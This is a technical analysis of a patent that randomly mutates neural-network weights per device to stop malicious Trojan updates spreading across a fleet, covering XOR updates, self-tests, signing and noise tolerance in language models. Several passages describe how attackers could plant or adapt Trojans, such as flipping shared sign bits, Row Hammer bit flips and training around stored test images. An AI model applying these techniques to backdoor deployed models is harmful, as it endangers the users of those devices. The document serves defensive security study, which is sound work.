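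Some of this sensitivity comes from how a language model produces its answer. Llama-3 writes one token at a time, each based on the ones before it, so a wrong token early in a calculation can affect all the later ones. Feng and colleagues also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a masked text over many rounds and can leave uncertain positions until later. At the same noise level, LLaDA-8B lost 10.5% of its score and Llama-3 lost 31.6%. A classifier gives only one answer per image, so its mistakes don't accumulate in this way.

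These figures leave out the average growth of the weights in one-way mutation, because Feng and colleagues' noise has a mean of zero. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor only scales the output of a bias-free ReLU network, but it affects a language model differently. A language model's attention layers multiply the results of two sets of weights and use a softmax to convert the products into shares of attention. If both sets grow by 2.5%, the products grow by about 5% and attention becomes more concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. For such models, shifts between −t/2 and t/2 seem better, since they avoid this growth and have the same variance.

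Chen and colleagues added noise of the same size to all weights, large or small. The table shows how another language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Noise added to the weights (standard deviation) | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues compare this pattern to a basin, because performance is nearly flat around the trained weights and collapses beyond a certain distance. The basin was wider in larger models, and Qwen2.5-32B's was nearly twice as wide as the 7B version's. Fang and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters. The full-precision versions broke down at noise levels of about 0.005 and above. They also report that 8-bit and 4-bit versions withstood more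 noise. That result is doubtful, because their program added noise only to parameters that carry gradients (the signals used in training), which may have left many of the compressed weights unchanged.

Converting absolute noise into a value of t requires knowing the typical size of a weight. If a typical weight is 0.02, then at t = 5% one-way mutation adds 0.0005 on average, with a scatter of about 0.0003. Both are well inside the flat part of the basin. Proportional shifts also have the advantage that they can't swamp a small weight, as absolute noise can.

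Chen and colleagues also found that different random directions gave almost the same curve, so a manufacturer's copies of a large model should perform about equally well, and badly damaged copies should be rare. This applies only to random changes. When they searched for the most harmful direction, even a short step along it destroyed the model's abilities. The copies' outputs may also differ visibly without being less accurate. Several randomly altered versions of Qwen2.5-7B all refused a request for help with hacking a government database, but each refusal was worded differently.

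A manufacturer can train the original model to tolerate mutation. Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with random noise on its weights at every step, so that the final weights would still work when disturbed. They compared its loss on ordinary text (lower is better) with that of a model trained in the usual way. Without noise on the weights, the specially trained model was slightly worse, at 3.11 compared with 3.05. With noise of 0.02, its loss was 3.19 and the other model's was 3.68. With noise of 0.035, the losses were 3.52 and 7.41. The slightly higher loss without noise might be acceptable if the manufacturer wanted a larger t than the model could otherwise tolerate.

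### Storage, updates and testing

A mutated copy runs as fast as the original and uses as much memory on the device, because it has the same number of weights and performs the same operations. The MUTARCH chips, by contrast, were slower and larger than ordinary ones. The manufacturer bears most of the additional costs of a mutated fleet.

Storage is the largest burden if the manufacturer keeps the full weights of every copy. Karam and Olney suggest compressing them, but this would save little space because the low-order bits of a mutated weight are close to random, and random bits do not compress. Discarding these bits would save space, but the stored version would no longer match the one on the device. The manufacturer could instead store a 16-byte seed for each device. A million devices would then need 16 megabytes plus one copy of the original model, instead of 237 terabytes for a million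 full copies of AlexNet.

The manufacturer's program must reproduce each copy to the last bit from its seed, so it must keep the same random number generator and rounding for as long as the devices are in use. The list of seeds must also be kept secret, and it is easy to steal. A thief who had both the list and the original model could rebuild every copy in the fleet.

Updates take more work than in a fleet of identical copies, where the manufacturer prepares and signs one file for every device. In Karam and Olney's procedure, the manufacturer improves the original model, mutates it to make a new set of copies, and assigns one to each device. Each device's update file contains the difference between its old and new copies, and the new weights then replace the old ones in the database. Since every device needs its own file, the manufacturer can't put a single download on servers around the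 world or let devices pass it to one another.

The update files are also larger than they need to be. Retraining may alter only a few layers, but new random numbers change almost every weight, so the update is about as large as the model. Reusing each device's random numbers would avoid this, because weights that retraining didn't alter would stay the same.

A device that has been switched off for a year may have missed an update, and the next update file will not fit its old weights. The manufacturer must therefore know which version each device is running and be able to recreate it. With seeds, this means keeping every version of the original model that is still in use and recording each device's version and seed.

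Testing also takes more work, because testing one copy no longer covers the whole fleet. Running 10,000 test images through each of a million copies takes ten billion classifications. Testing on that scale is feasible for a digit reader but not for a large language model, whose manufacturer would have to test a sample of the copies and infer how the rest behave. Customer complaints would also be harder to investigate, because one device may misclassify a borderline image that another gets right. To reproduce the mistake, engineers would first have to recreate that customer's copy.

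## Why would a malicious update built for one copy fail on another?

In Olney and Karam's protection, the format of the update file makes a malicious change built for one copy fail on another. The mutated copies are so similar that most changes to one would otherwise work on the others. The protection therefore depends on the manufacturer sending every device its own update file, which uses extra bandwidth and storage.

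### The XOR update

Manufacturers usually update a network by sending the device a complete new model to replace the old one. In *Deploying neural-trojan-resistant convolutional neural networks*, Karam and Olney object that an attacker can intercept such a file, alter it and send it on. Their own update file records only which bits have to change. It uses the operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

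The manufacturer's program takes a device's old and new weights and writes old XOR new into the file for each weight. The device then combines the file with its stored weights, again by XOR. Each 1 in the file flips a bit and each 0 leaves one alone, so the device ends up with exactly the new weights:

old XOR (old XOR new) = new

Suppose a weight has six bits after the binary point, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64. Copy A stores 1.011111, or about 1.484, and the attacker's retraining raises it to 1.100000, or 1.5. All six bits change, so the XOR file contains 111111. Copy B stores another mutated version of the same weight, 1.100010, or about 1.531.

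| Format of the update | Contents for this weight | Copy A becomes | Copy B becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 111111 | 1.100000, or 1.500 (+1.1%) | 1.011101, or 1.453 (−5.1%) |
| Additive | +1/64 | 1.100000, or 1.500 (+1.1%) | 1.100011, or 1.547 (+1.0%) |
| Whole file | 1.100000 | 1.100000, or 1.500 (+1.1%) | 1.100000, or 1.500 (−2.0%) |

Flipping a bit adds its place value to the weight if the bit was 0 and subtracts it if the bit was 1. In copy A, the first bit adds 32/64 and the other five together subtract 31/64, so the weight rises by 1/64, as intended. Copy B starts with different bits, so the first bit subtracts 32/64, the others add a net 27/64, and the weight falls by 5/64.

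The additive update raises copy B's weight by 1.0%, almost exactly as the attacker wanted, even though the two copies differ by 3%. Small differences between weights therefore don't stop an additive update. The protection comes from XOR, which acts on bits that differ between the copies. However, the patent's first and broadest claim doesn't specify the format of the update file, and XOR appears only in narrower claims. A manufacturer who mutated the weights but sent additive updates would have very little protection.

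### How far the weights miss their target

Karam and Olney attribute the failure to an "XOR mismatch" without calculating its size. A rough estimate is possible for weights with many bits. If an update should change a weight by a fraction δ, and the two copies of that weight differ by a fraction D, the second copy misses its intended value by about

2√(δD)

This is a root-mean-square figure, so occasional large misses raise it a lot. They happen near values such as 1.5, where a small change flips many consecutive bits. At t = 5%, two copies of a weight differ by 1.7% on average, which gives the following misses.

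| Intended change | Typical miss on another copy |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.26% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 8% |

A 0.1% change to a weight is lost in an error eight times its size, which is as likely to raise the weight as to lower it. The copy may still work well, because mutation at t = 5% already scatters the weights by 1.4%, and that barely reduced the digit classifier's accuracy. By this estimate, an update must change the weights by roughly 0.3% before the XOR errors are as large as the scatter from mutation. In Karam and Olney's trials, though, the misapplied updates measurably reduced accuracy.

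They describe this loss as an amplification of the Trojan's impact. Based on the arithmetic, XOR seems instead to add random errors to the attacker's change, which may or may not overwhelm it.

Large changes to a weight transfer to other copies better than small ones. Suppose copy A stores 1.010100 and copy B stores 1.010110, and the attacker wants to raise A's weight to 1.110100, or 1.813. The update file contains 100000. Applying it to copy B gives 1.110110, or 1.844, which is within 2% of the attacker's value. In general, copy B's new weight matches the attacker's in every bit where the two old weights agreed. The copies always agree in the sign, nearly always in the exponent and usually in the first few bits of the significand.

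### XOR files that fit every copy

An attacker who understands the method can flip only bits that all copies share. Flipping the sign bit turns 1.484 into −1.484 on copy A and 1.531 into −1.531 on copy B. Flipping the lowest exponent bit instead halves both weights. An update like this has nearly the same effect on every mutated copy, and the attacker needs only one device to design it.

Making the copies differ restricts the attacker to crude changes, but a few of these can be enough for a Trojan. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) belongs to a line of research in which the attacker searches for an installed network's most critical bits and a matching trigger, then flips those bits in memory. One way to flip them is Row Hammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. The attack that Karam and Olney cite needed only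 84 flipped bits. Whether an attacker could succeed with as few flips using only sign and exponent bits depends on the network and its number format. Karam and Olney tested only updates from retraining, which changes many weights slightly.

### Mutated and reordered copies compared

Reordering a network's hidden units also protects against additive updates, because the change reaches the wrong unit. Suppose an attacker's update adds 0.1 to the first stored weight, 0.5, of the two-unit network in the reordering example. With inputs of 1 and 0, this raises the network's output from 1.2 to 1.4. In a copy that stores the two units in the opposite order, the same update changes a weight of −0.3 to −0.2, and the output stays at 1.2. With inputs of 1 and 2, the output rises by 0.2 in the original and by 0.3 in the reordered copy.

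An XOR file also modifies the wrong unit, and it can do more damage there than on a mutated copy because unrelated weights often have different exponents. For example, updating a weight from 0.498 to 0.503 flips the two lowest exponent bits. Applying the same two flips to a weight of 0.15 makes it larger than 1.

| Format of the update | On a mutated copy | On a reordered copy |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | Small changes turn into random errors; large ones and flips of shared bits mostly carry over | Changes the wrong units, sometimes by a large factor |
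| Additive | Works almost as intended | Changes the wrong units |
| Whole file | Works exactly as intended | Works exactly as intended |

An update that replaces the whole file defeats both kinds of difference, because it replaces all of the copy's weights and their order. If the attacker instead overwrites single weights in memory, as Costales and colleagues did, the result depends on the kind of difference. On a mutated copy, the overwritten weights get the attacker's exact values and their neighbours are only a few per cent off, but on a reordered copy the new values replace weights of the wrong units.

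Adapters, the small files of weight changes with which developers specialise large language models, are additive, so mutation would hardly affect them.

### What the attacker must not know or control

XOR updates protect a device only if it refuses every other kind. If it also accepts whole model files, an attacker can easily avoid the mismatch by sending one. But devices must be able to load a complete model when they leave the factory and when something has gone wrong. Karam and Olney suggest that the victim of a bad update return to a baseline configuration. If that baseline arrives over the network as an ordinary model file, an attacker can imitate it. Keeping a backup of the baseline on the device, in memory that updates cannot overwrite, would avoid this.

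The target device's weights also have to stay secret. Anyone who knows them can compute the XOR file for any change, and the device will apply it correctly. An attacker could get the weights from the manufacturer's database, or run a program on the target that reads them and prepares the file there.

Karam and Olney argue that someone who intercepts a legitimate XOR file cannot infer the actual weights from it. This is roughly true if the manufacturer draws new random numbers for every update, because the low-order bits of the old and new weights are then almost independent. It is not true if the manufacturer reuses each device's random numbers to keep the files small, because every copy's weights then change by the same percentages, which an attacker can read off their own device. Suppose the attacker knows that a weight rose by 1/64 and intercepts the entry 111111. The only six-bit weight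 between 1 and 2 that changes in all six bits and stays below 2 after that rise is 1.011111, so the attacker has found the old weight exactly. With real weights, the attacker could usually recover only some of the bits, but the manufacturer should still encrypt the files, which the patent allows.

Encryption alone may not prevent someone from altering a file in transit. An attacker who knows none of the weights can flip the sign bit of one entry in an unprotected XOR file, which gives the device's new weight the wrong sign. Some forms of encryption let such a flip pass through unchanged. An attacker could also record a file and send it again. Because XOR undoes itself, applying the file a second time restores the old weights. The manufacturer may have replaced the old model because of a flaw, and the self-test would detect its return only if it was measurably less accurate.

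### A formula for the attacker's difficulty

Karam and Olney also offer a formula for how hard it is to adapt a malicious update to another copy:

d = W × opt(perturb(f))

The attacker perturbs each weight and searches for a value that helps activate the Trojan without lowering the model's accuracy. Karam and Olney conclude that this search gets harder as the number of weights (W) and the precision of their floating-point significands (f) increase.

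The formula for d uses "perturb" and "opt" without defining them as functions, so nobody can calculate d for a given network. It also omits the mutation threshold t. With t = 0, all copies are identical and the attacker has nothing to adapt, yet d stays the same.

Multiplying by W assumes that the attacker has to solve a separate problem for each weight. But retraining adjusts all the weights together, and an attacker who patches a model can leave most of them unchanged, as Costales and colleagues did. Precision is also a doubtful measure, because extra low-order bits make a copy's exact contents harder to guess but barely affect its behaviour.

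A security proof would specify what the attacker knows and can do, then put an upper limit on their chance of success. To guess a random 128-bit cryptographic key, an attacker must get every bit right, and there are 2^128 possibilities. The exact weights of a mutated copy are even harder to guess, since a single 32-bit weight has hundreds of thousands of possible values at t = 5% and AlexNet has 62 million weights, but a malicious update can succeed without the attacker knowing any of the low-order bits.

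### What several captured copies reveal

An attacker who buys several devices can average their weights. As the number of copies n grows, each average approaches the original weight times the common factor 1 + t/2, with a standard deviation of t/√(12n) of the original weight. At t = 5%, that is 1.4% for one copy, 0.7% for four and 0.14% for a hundred.

The attacker can learn even more from the extreme values, because mutation only moves weights away from zero. If two copies of a weight are 0.5155 and 0.5020, the original must be between 0.5155/1.05, or about 0.491, and 0.5020. Among a hundred copies, the smallest value is on average within 0.05% of the original, and this estimate does not contain the common factor.

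An attacker who knows the original network can infer little about the exact bits of a device's copy, because each device's random numbers are independent of the others. With one copy, an attacker can predict a weight on another device with a standard error of 2.0%. Perfect knowledge of the original reduces the error to 1.4%. Even then, a weight of 1.5 in the 32-bit format would have about 600,000 possible stored values. In the 16-bit format, which many devices use to save memory, it would have about 77, making the stored value much easier to guess.

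The original is more useful to the attacker for practice. An attacker with good estimates of the original and of t can run the mutation procedure, make thousands of trial copies and look for an XOR file that passes the self-test on most of them. Testing on these copies would remove much of the uncertainty about how other devices will react to the file.

A poor random number generator would reveal far more. A generator with 32-bit seeds can produce only 4.3 billion different copies. An attacker who knows the original could try every seed until one reproduces a captured copy. If the manufacturer had assigned seeds in sequence, the attacker could then work out the weights of all other devices. The manufacturer needs long, unpredictable seeds and a generator designed for cryptography.

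### Signed updates

A more established way to keep out malicious updates is for the manufacturer to sign every genuine update with a secret key. Each device checks the signature with a matching public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the secret one. Olney and Karam's attacker does not have the secret key, so devices that check signatures properly reject the malicious update whether or not their copies of the network are identical.

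*A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things*, a design guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how small connected devices can check updates. Each update comes with a signed description, called a manifest, that contains a digest of the new software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. The manifest also contains a sequence number, and devices must reject any update with a lower number than one they have already received, so an attacker can't bring back an old version.

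The IETF requires an update that records only differences to name the digest of the software it applies to, because such an update can break a device that holds a different version. For a mutated fleet, this rule would produce the one-to-one match between update and copy that Karam and Olney want from XOR. Copy B's weights have a different digest from copy A's, so device B would reject A's file before changing any weights. The check would also stop additive updates and flips of shared sign bits.

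The IETF considers it unlikely that an update applied to the wrong version would produce working but vulnerable software. Karam and Olney rely on a similar expectation, but it is more reliable for ordinary programs than for neural networks. A few wrong bits in a program's instructions tend to crash it, whereas a network keeps working when all its weights are a few per cent off. For a device that runs a network, it is therefore better to check the digest than to wait for visible damage.

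### A separate key for each device

A manufacturer can also give every device its own cryptographic key. *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025), a draft standard that builds on the IETF's design, lists machine-learning models among the files to protect. The sender encrypts the file with a randomly generated content key, then encrypts the content key separately with each device's key, so the large file is the same for every device and only the small encrypted key differs. The draft strongly discourages using one shared key for all devices, because an attacker who obtained it could encrypt files for the whole fleet.

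This arrangement requires much less device-specific data than a mutated fleet. An encrypted content key takes up a few dozen bytes, whereas the update for a mutated copy can be as large as the model. The draft also has an option for files that differ from device to device, with a separate content key for each, which a manufacturer with mutated copies would need.

Encrypting the file with a device's key hides it from eavesdroppers, but a signature is still needed to prove where it came from. The draft does not cover physical attacks on the device. An attacker who takes their own device apart may recover its key and decrypted model, as Olney and Karam assume, but that key does not decrypt files for other devices.

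Karam and colleagues, who proposed making chips differ from one another, gave several reasons not to rely on encryption alone. An attacker can sometimes extract a key by measuring a chip's power consumption, and an untrusted factory may have programmed the key. Public-key methods can require too much power and chip area for the simplest devices. They proposed diversity as an addition to encryption, or as a substitute for it on devices with almost no spare resources. The argument about resources is weaker for neural networks, because a car with enough computing power to run an image classifier can also check a signature.

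### If signing fails

Signatures fail when attackers obtain the key or control a machine that is allowed to use it. The IETF gives the example of an attacker who breaks into an online signing server and has it sign malicious files without seeing the key. Malware on a developer's computer can also alter an update before anyone signs it. Tschofenig and colleagues say that under current standard practice, an update's distributor encrypts it for each device and signs the manifest again. The distributor usually does this online, which exposes the signing operation to intruders. Tschofenig's group instead recommends a two-layer manifest, which lets the distributor encrypt updates but not replace the author's signature.

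The IETF warns that if an attacker controls a sender that the devices trust, "the possibilities for defense are limited". The value of diversity in that case depends on what else the attacker has.

| What the attacker controls | Identical copies | Mutated copies that accept only XOR updates |
|---|---|---|
| The signing key and the weights of one device | One file works on every device | A retrained update picks up random errors on other devices; flips of shared bits may still work |
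| The signing key and the database of weights | One file works on every device | The attacker makes a working file for each device |
| The original model, before the manufacturer makes the copies | All copies contain the Trojan | All copies contain the Trojan |

Diversity helps only in the first of these cases, where a digest check would make it more effective. The attacker would have to specify the digest of each target's current model, which they cannot compute without the model's weights. They might find the digest in an earlier manifest, so the manufacturer should encrypt the part that contains it, as the IETF's design allows.

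The manufacturer must also keep the signing key and the weights on separate systems. But the program that prepares updates for a mutated fleet needs every device's weights and must send its files for signing. An intruder who takes over that program can therefore use it to produce a correctly fitted and signed file for every device, without obtaining the key or copying the weights.

Separate device keys offer similar protection if each device requires proof that the sender knows its key. A thief with only the signing key then couldn't update any device, even if all the copies were identical. Mutation could still help if a software fault let an attacker skip the signature and key checks but not the XOR step. The device would apply the attacker's file, and its self-test would have to detect the resulting errors.

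## What did the experiments on transferred Trojans find?

Karam and Olney measured how much accuracy a copy of their digit classifier lost when it received a malicious update built for another copy. On average, it lost two to three times as much as the copy the update was built for. Whether a device would detect the loss depends on how many test images it stores and how many new errors it is set to allow.

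### The design of the trials

In *Deploying neural-trojan-resistant convolutional neural networks*, Karam and Olney describe the same procedure for every fleet:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the original model at one value of the mutation threshold t.
2. Pick 30 of them at random.
3. Attack each of the 30 by retraining it on data with flipped labels, and measure its loss of accuracy.
4. Compute the XOR file for this change.
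5. Apply this file to the other copies in the fleet and measure their average loss.

Karam and Olney varied t from 1% to 5%, the largest value that had not reduced accuracy, in steps of 0.2 percentage points. They tested 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the network and four ways of retraining it. Across the 21 values of t, this made 168 fleets and 5,040 attacks. If every update went to all 999 other copies, the trials included about five million transfers.

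The four retraining configurations differed in learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, the batch size is the number of images used in each step, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Two configurations had a learning rate of 0.001. The other two had a rate of 0.005 and a shorter training time. Karam and Olney expected these two to change the weights more and therefore cause larger losses on other copies.

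They also expected large batches to soften the attack, reasoning that a large batch contains fewer mislabelled images. A larger random batch contains more of them, but each contributes less to the step: 1/128 in a batch of 128 images, compared with 1/32 in a batch of 32. Karra (2020) used a software framework to produce a large set of digit classifiers containing Trojans with triggers, and found that batch size also affected whether these Trojans took hold, as did the kind of trigger and the share of poisoned training images.

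The attacker in these trials reused the original training data. Only the flipped labels were new, so retraining changed the network's weights little. An attacker who had only similar data would probably change them more.

### When 1s become 7s

Karam and Olney illustrate the outcome with an attack that makes the classifier read more 1s as 7s. They present the results as confusion matrices, in which each row stands for a true digit, each column stands for the classifier's answer, and each cell counts the images with that combination. They subtracted the counts before the update from those after it, so a 3 in the row for 1 and the column for 7 would mean that the classifier now misreads three more 1s as 7s. They describe positive numbers as a deterioration and negative ones as an improvement, but the reverse is true on the diagonal, where the cells count correct answers.

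The first matrix belongs to M_i, the copy for which the attacker built the update. After the update, M_i misreads slightly more 1s as 7s, but its overall accuracy stays the same. This can happen because most of the retraining data is still correct, so retraining also fixes other mistakes. For example, if six more 1s are read as 7s, but two fewer 7s are read as 1s and four errors among the other digits disappear, the total number of errors doesn't change. The update would pass a self-test that measures only overall accuracy, but it might fail one that counts the errors for each digit separately.

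The second matrix is for M_j, another copy from the same fleet, which had a t of 5%. The same file lowered this copy's accuracy by an amount Karam and Olney call significant, and the attack was no longer stealthy. They write in one sentence that M_i breaks after its own update, but the rest of the passage shows that they mean M_j.

### How much more the other copies lost

The configuration that changed the weights most had a learning rate of 0.005, a batch size of 128 and 50 epochs. With it, the attacked copies lost an average of 0.4% of their accuracy. Across all four configurations, the other copies lost two to three times as much as the attacked ones, which for this configuration would be roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. In a further trial, the attacked copy lost 0.15% and the rest of the fleet lost 0.5%, or 3.3 times as much. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, those losses are 15 and 50 images.

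The drop of 15 correctly classified images also limits how often the attack can have worked. The test set contains 1,135 images of a 1. If all 15 new errors were 1s read as 7s, the attack worked on 1.3% of the 1s, or somewhat more if retraining corrected errors elsewhere. Gu and colleagues' single-pixel trigger reduced accuracy by about as much but worked on almost every image that carried it.

Karam and Olney also report that 85% of 1,000 copies lost at least twice as much accuracy as the attacked copy. The other 150 lost less than twice as much, and some of them may have lost almost nothing. In a fleet of a million devices, the same share would be 150,000. The 85% figure seems to describe one update, so the share could be different for another.

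A ratio of accuracy losses is an awkward measure of how visible an attack is, because a device can only notice errors on its own test images. If an update makes the attacked copy misclassify one more image in 10,000 and the other copies three more, the others lose three times as much accuracy, but most self-tests would miss both losses. No ratio can be calculated for M_i, because its accuracy did not fall. The trial with losses of 0.15% and 0.5% is more useful because it gives the absolute size of each loss.

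### How many test images a device needs

Karam and Olney use that trial to estimate how many images a self-test needs. The 0.15% loss of accuracy on the attacker's device is one image in 667, so they expect a test with 667 images to catch it. The 0.5% loss on the other copies is one image in 200, so 200 images should be enough there. An update could therefore pass a test of, say, 300 images on the attacker's own device but fail it on most others.

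One extra error on average does not guarantee one in every test. If an update makes a fraction p of all images go wrong, and a device raises the alarm after a single extra error, the chance that N randomly chosen images miss the attack is

(1 − p)^N

With 200 images, the chance of missing a 0.5% loss is 0.995^200, or 37%, so more than a third of the other devices would accept the update. The chance of missing a 0.15% loss with 667 images is also 37%. To catch an attack 95% of the time, a device needs about three times as many images as Karam and Olney calculate, roughly 600 for the larger loss and 2,000 for the smaller one.

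| Images in the self-test | Catches a loss of 0.15% (attacker's copy) | Catches a loss of 0.5% (other copies) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 39% |
| 200 | 26% | 63% |
| 344 | 40% | 82% |
| 667 | 63% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |

With 1,000 images, the self-test catches nearly every transferred update, but it also catches 78% of the attacks on the attacker's own device, so much of the detection at that size doesn't depend on mutation. The two detection rates differ most at about 344 images, by 42 percentage points.

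With mutation, an update that passes the test on the attacker's device is no longer certain to pass on the others, even when the test is too small to stop every transfer.

### False alarms

A device that rejects any update that causes one extra error will also reject many harmless ones. A genuine update usually corrects some answers and spoils a few others, and on a small test set the spoiled answers may outnumber the corrected ones by chance. Karam and Olney nevertheless suggest that a device could discard an update if accuracy falls "by a certain amount (or even at all)".

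The next table shows how this would work out under assumed numbers of spoiled and corrected answers. Suppose that, for every 10,000 images,

- a harmless update spoils 10 answers and corrects 10;
- the malicious update spoils 25 and corrects 10 on the attacker's copy, a net loss of 0.15%;
- the same malicious update spoils 70 and corrects 20 on other copies, a net loss of 0.5%.

| Images in the self-test | Net loss that triggers an alarm | Harmless update | Attacker's copy | Other copies |
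|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 or more | 15% | 34% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 1 or more | 35% | 70% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 3 or more | 4% | 28% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 1 or more | 46% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 25 or more | Almost 0% | 5% | Over 99% |

If devices reject every update that lowers their test accuracy, more test images make false alarms more common. A larger test is more likely to include an image that the update causes the model to get wrong. For an update that leaves overall accuracy unchanged, the chance of a net loss approaches one half as the test grows. An update that corrects 20 answers in 10,000 and spoils 10 improves the model, but about 18% of devices with 1,000 test images would still reject it.

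With 10,000 images and a limit of 25, harmless updates pass in this example, the malicious update passes on the attacker's copy, and nearly all other copies reject it. Karam and Olney mention a self-test of 10,000 images when they report that 85% of copies lost at least twice as much, and a test of that size could use this difference between the copies. But the figure of over 99% is based on every other copy losing 0.5%. Copies that lose less than 0.25% would mostly accept the update.

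The device should use the same images before and after the update, as Karam and Olney intend. Only the answers that changed then contribute to the error, so in the example with 10,000 images, the net loss of 50 on another copy has a standard deviation of √(70 + 20), or about 9.5 images. With a fresh set of images for the second measurement, the standard deviation would be about 16, because one set may contain more badly written digits than the other.

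Ten thousand MNIST images take up about 8 megabytes at one byte per pixel, which most devices have room for. Ten thousand road photographs of 100 kilobytes each would take up a gigabyte. They would also need correct labels and have to cover the signs, weather and lighting in which an attack might matter.

### Pooling reports from many devices

Karam and Olney propose that the manufacturer also collect the accuracy losses that devices measure after an update. A loss too small for one device to recognise may be obvious in the average of many. In the example above, another copy with 200 test images loses one correct answer on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so one report is weak evidence of a real loss. The average of 100 reports has a standard error of 0.13, so a mean loss of one answer is much larger than chance would explain.

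The calculation assumes that devices store different test images. If they all store the same 200 images, an unusual selection distorts every report in the same way, and collecting more reports does not correct it. If the copies of the network were also identical, every report would be the same.

Giving each device its own test images would also help a fleet without mutation. A malicious update that lowers the accuracy of every identical copy by 0.15% would lose each device an average of 0.3 of its 200 correct answers. The manufacturer would need about 200 reports for this loss to be five standard errors above zero. In a mutated fleet with losses of 0.5%, about 45 reports would be enough. Mutation therefore cuts the number of reports needed to roughly a quarter, but 200 reports are not hard to get from a fleet of a million. Varying the test images is also much cheaper than varying the models,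 because devices can still share one update file.

The manufacturer may be able to detect the attack without statistics if each device reports the digest of every update it installs. A single report of a file the manufacturer never issued would reveal an intruder. Accuracy reports are more useful when the malicious file came through the manufacturer's own update system and appears in its records as genuine.

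Pooling has other limits. The first devices to install the update are already running it when the evidence arrives, unless they keep using the old weights until the manufacturer approves the new ones. An attacker who controls a device's network connection can hold back its report. And if the attacker sends the update to only a dozen chosen cars, their losses barely change the average of a large fleet. The manufacturer would have to look for small groups with unusual results, which would bring back the problem of false alarms.

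### What Karam and Olney did not measure

The patent reports no attack success rate for a Trojan with a trigger. Its self-test checks for a rise in the error rate on ordinary images, but such a Trojan may hardly raise it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting Trojans, notes that a user will not learn of the misclassification unless an input carries the Trojan.

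Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) had already measured how many triggers each of three defences stopped in *Neural Trojans*. Retraining the network kept 94.1% of triggers from activating the Trojan, and processing the inputs before classification made 90.2% ineffective. A detector for unusual inputs found 99.8% of the triggers but had a false-alarm rate of 12.2%. Karam and Olney report no false-alarm rate for their self-test.

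The digit classifier would have suited a trial with triggers. Karra had produced a set of MNIST classifiers with Trojans by 2020, before Karam and Olney applied for their patent. His team ran Neural Cleanse, an established detection method, on these models and found anomalies only about 18% of the time. Even on digits, a Trojan with a trigger can be hard to find in a finished model, so a method that made it visible on other copies would be valuable.

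Even for label flipping, accuracy alone does not show whether the attack transferred. A copy that loses 0.5% in accuracy may read more 1s as 7s than the attacked copy does, about as many, or no more than before the update. In the last case, the attacker has only damaged the classifier. The worst case is a copy that accepts the update and then confuses the digits as the attacker wants. Karam and Olney do not report how many copies did both, and this can't be inferred from the 85% figure, which describes the copies' losses and not their remaining errors on 1s.

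The trials also didn't compare the attack with other kinds of update. Applying the attacker's changes by addition as well would have shown how much of the extra loss came from the XOR mismatch. Karam and Olney could also have sent copies a genuine update meant for another device. A mismatch should reduce accuracy whether or not the change is malicious, so the self-test probably detects files that don't fit the device rather than Trojans as such. That would still stop an attack from spreading, but a device could do the same by checking a digest.

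All the reported transfers took place on one small network for one easy task. Karam and Olney describe no attack on AlexNet or any other large network. An XOR mismatch might disrupt a larger network more, because it has more weights to disturb, or less, because each neuron adds up more contributions and independent errors cancel more completely. The digit classifier's 99% accuracy also made small losses easy to see. On a less accurate sign detector, a genuine update would probably change more answers, so the manufacturer might have to accept larger losses before raising an alarm.

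The attacker in the trials does not adapt to the defence. They retrain one copy as if all the others were identical and send the resulting file unchanged. Karam and Olney did not test attackers who practise on simulated copies, restrict the update to bits that all copies share, or exploit the self-test. Someone who owns a device may be able to read its stored test images, add them to the retraining data with correct labels and train until the model classifies them with a wide margin. If other devices store the same images, small errors from the XOR mismatch might then leave those answers correct while corrupting others that the test doesn't check. Storing different test images on each device would make this much harder.

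No independent group seems to have repeated the trials, so the evidence for the two-to-threefold loss comes from one team's work with a single attack method. A different training run of the original model could change the ratio.

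## Which Trojans carry over even when the copies differ?

Karam and Olney tested whether an update file built for one copy also works on another. A Trojan may also reach many copies because it was already in the original model when the manufacturer copied it, or because the attacker used a change that works whatever the exact weights are. Small random shifts of the weights probably won't stop either. A model can also pick up a Trojan by training on another model's outputs, and it is harder to predict how small shifts would affect that.

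### A Trojan in the original model

Stochastic parameter mutation preserves both normal classification and Trojans because it changes the answer only when the top two scores are nearly equal. An attacker who wants a trigger to work reliably makes the false class score far higher than the others, so the top two scores are rarely close on triggered inputs.

Suppose a picture of a car scores 10 for "car" and 4 for "bird", and the trigger adds 15 to "bird" through a chain of five positive weights, one per layer. The triggered picture then scores 19 for "bird". With one-way shifts at t = 0.05, positive weights can only grow, so the Trojan adds at least 15 in every copy and about 17 on average. The score for "car" rises only to about 11.3, still far below the score for "bird".

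The Trojan must also stay inactive on ordinary images. Suppose one of its neurons, in the fifth layer, has a bias of −1, and its weighted inputs add up to at most 0.9 on ordinary images and to 5 on triggered ones. Mutation doesn't change the bias but raises the weighted inputs in that layer by about 13%, to at most 1.02 on ordinary images and 5.66 on triggered ones. The neuron now outputs up to 0.02 on a few ordinary images and 4.66 on triggered ones. An output as small as 0.02 would hardly ever change an answer.

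Both examples depend on a wide margin. If the attacker changed the weights just enough to create the Trojan, random shifts could break it in some copies.

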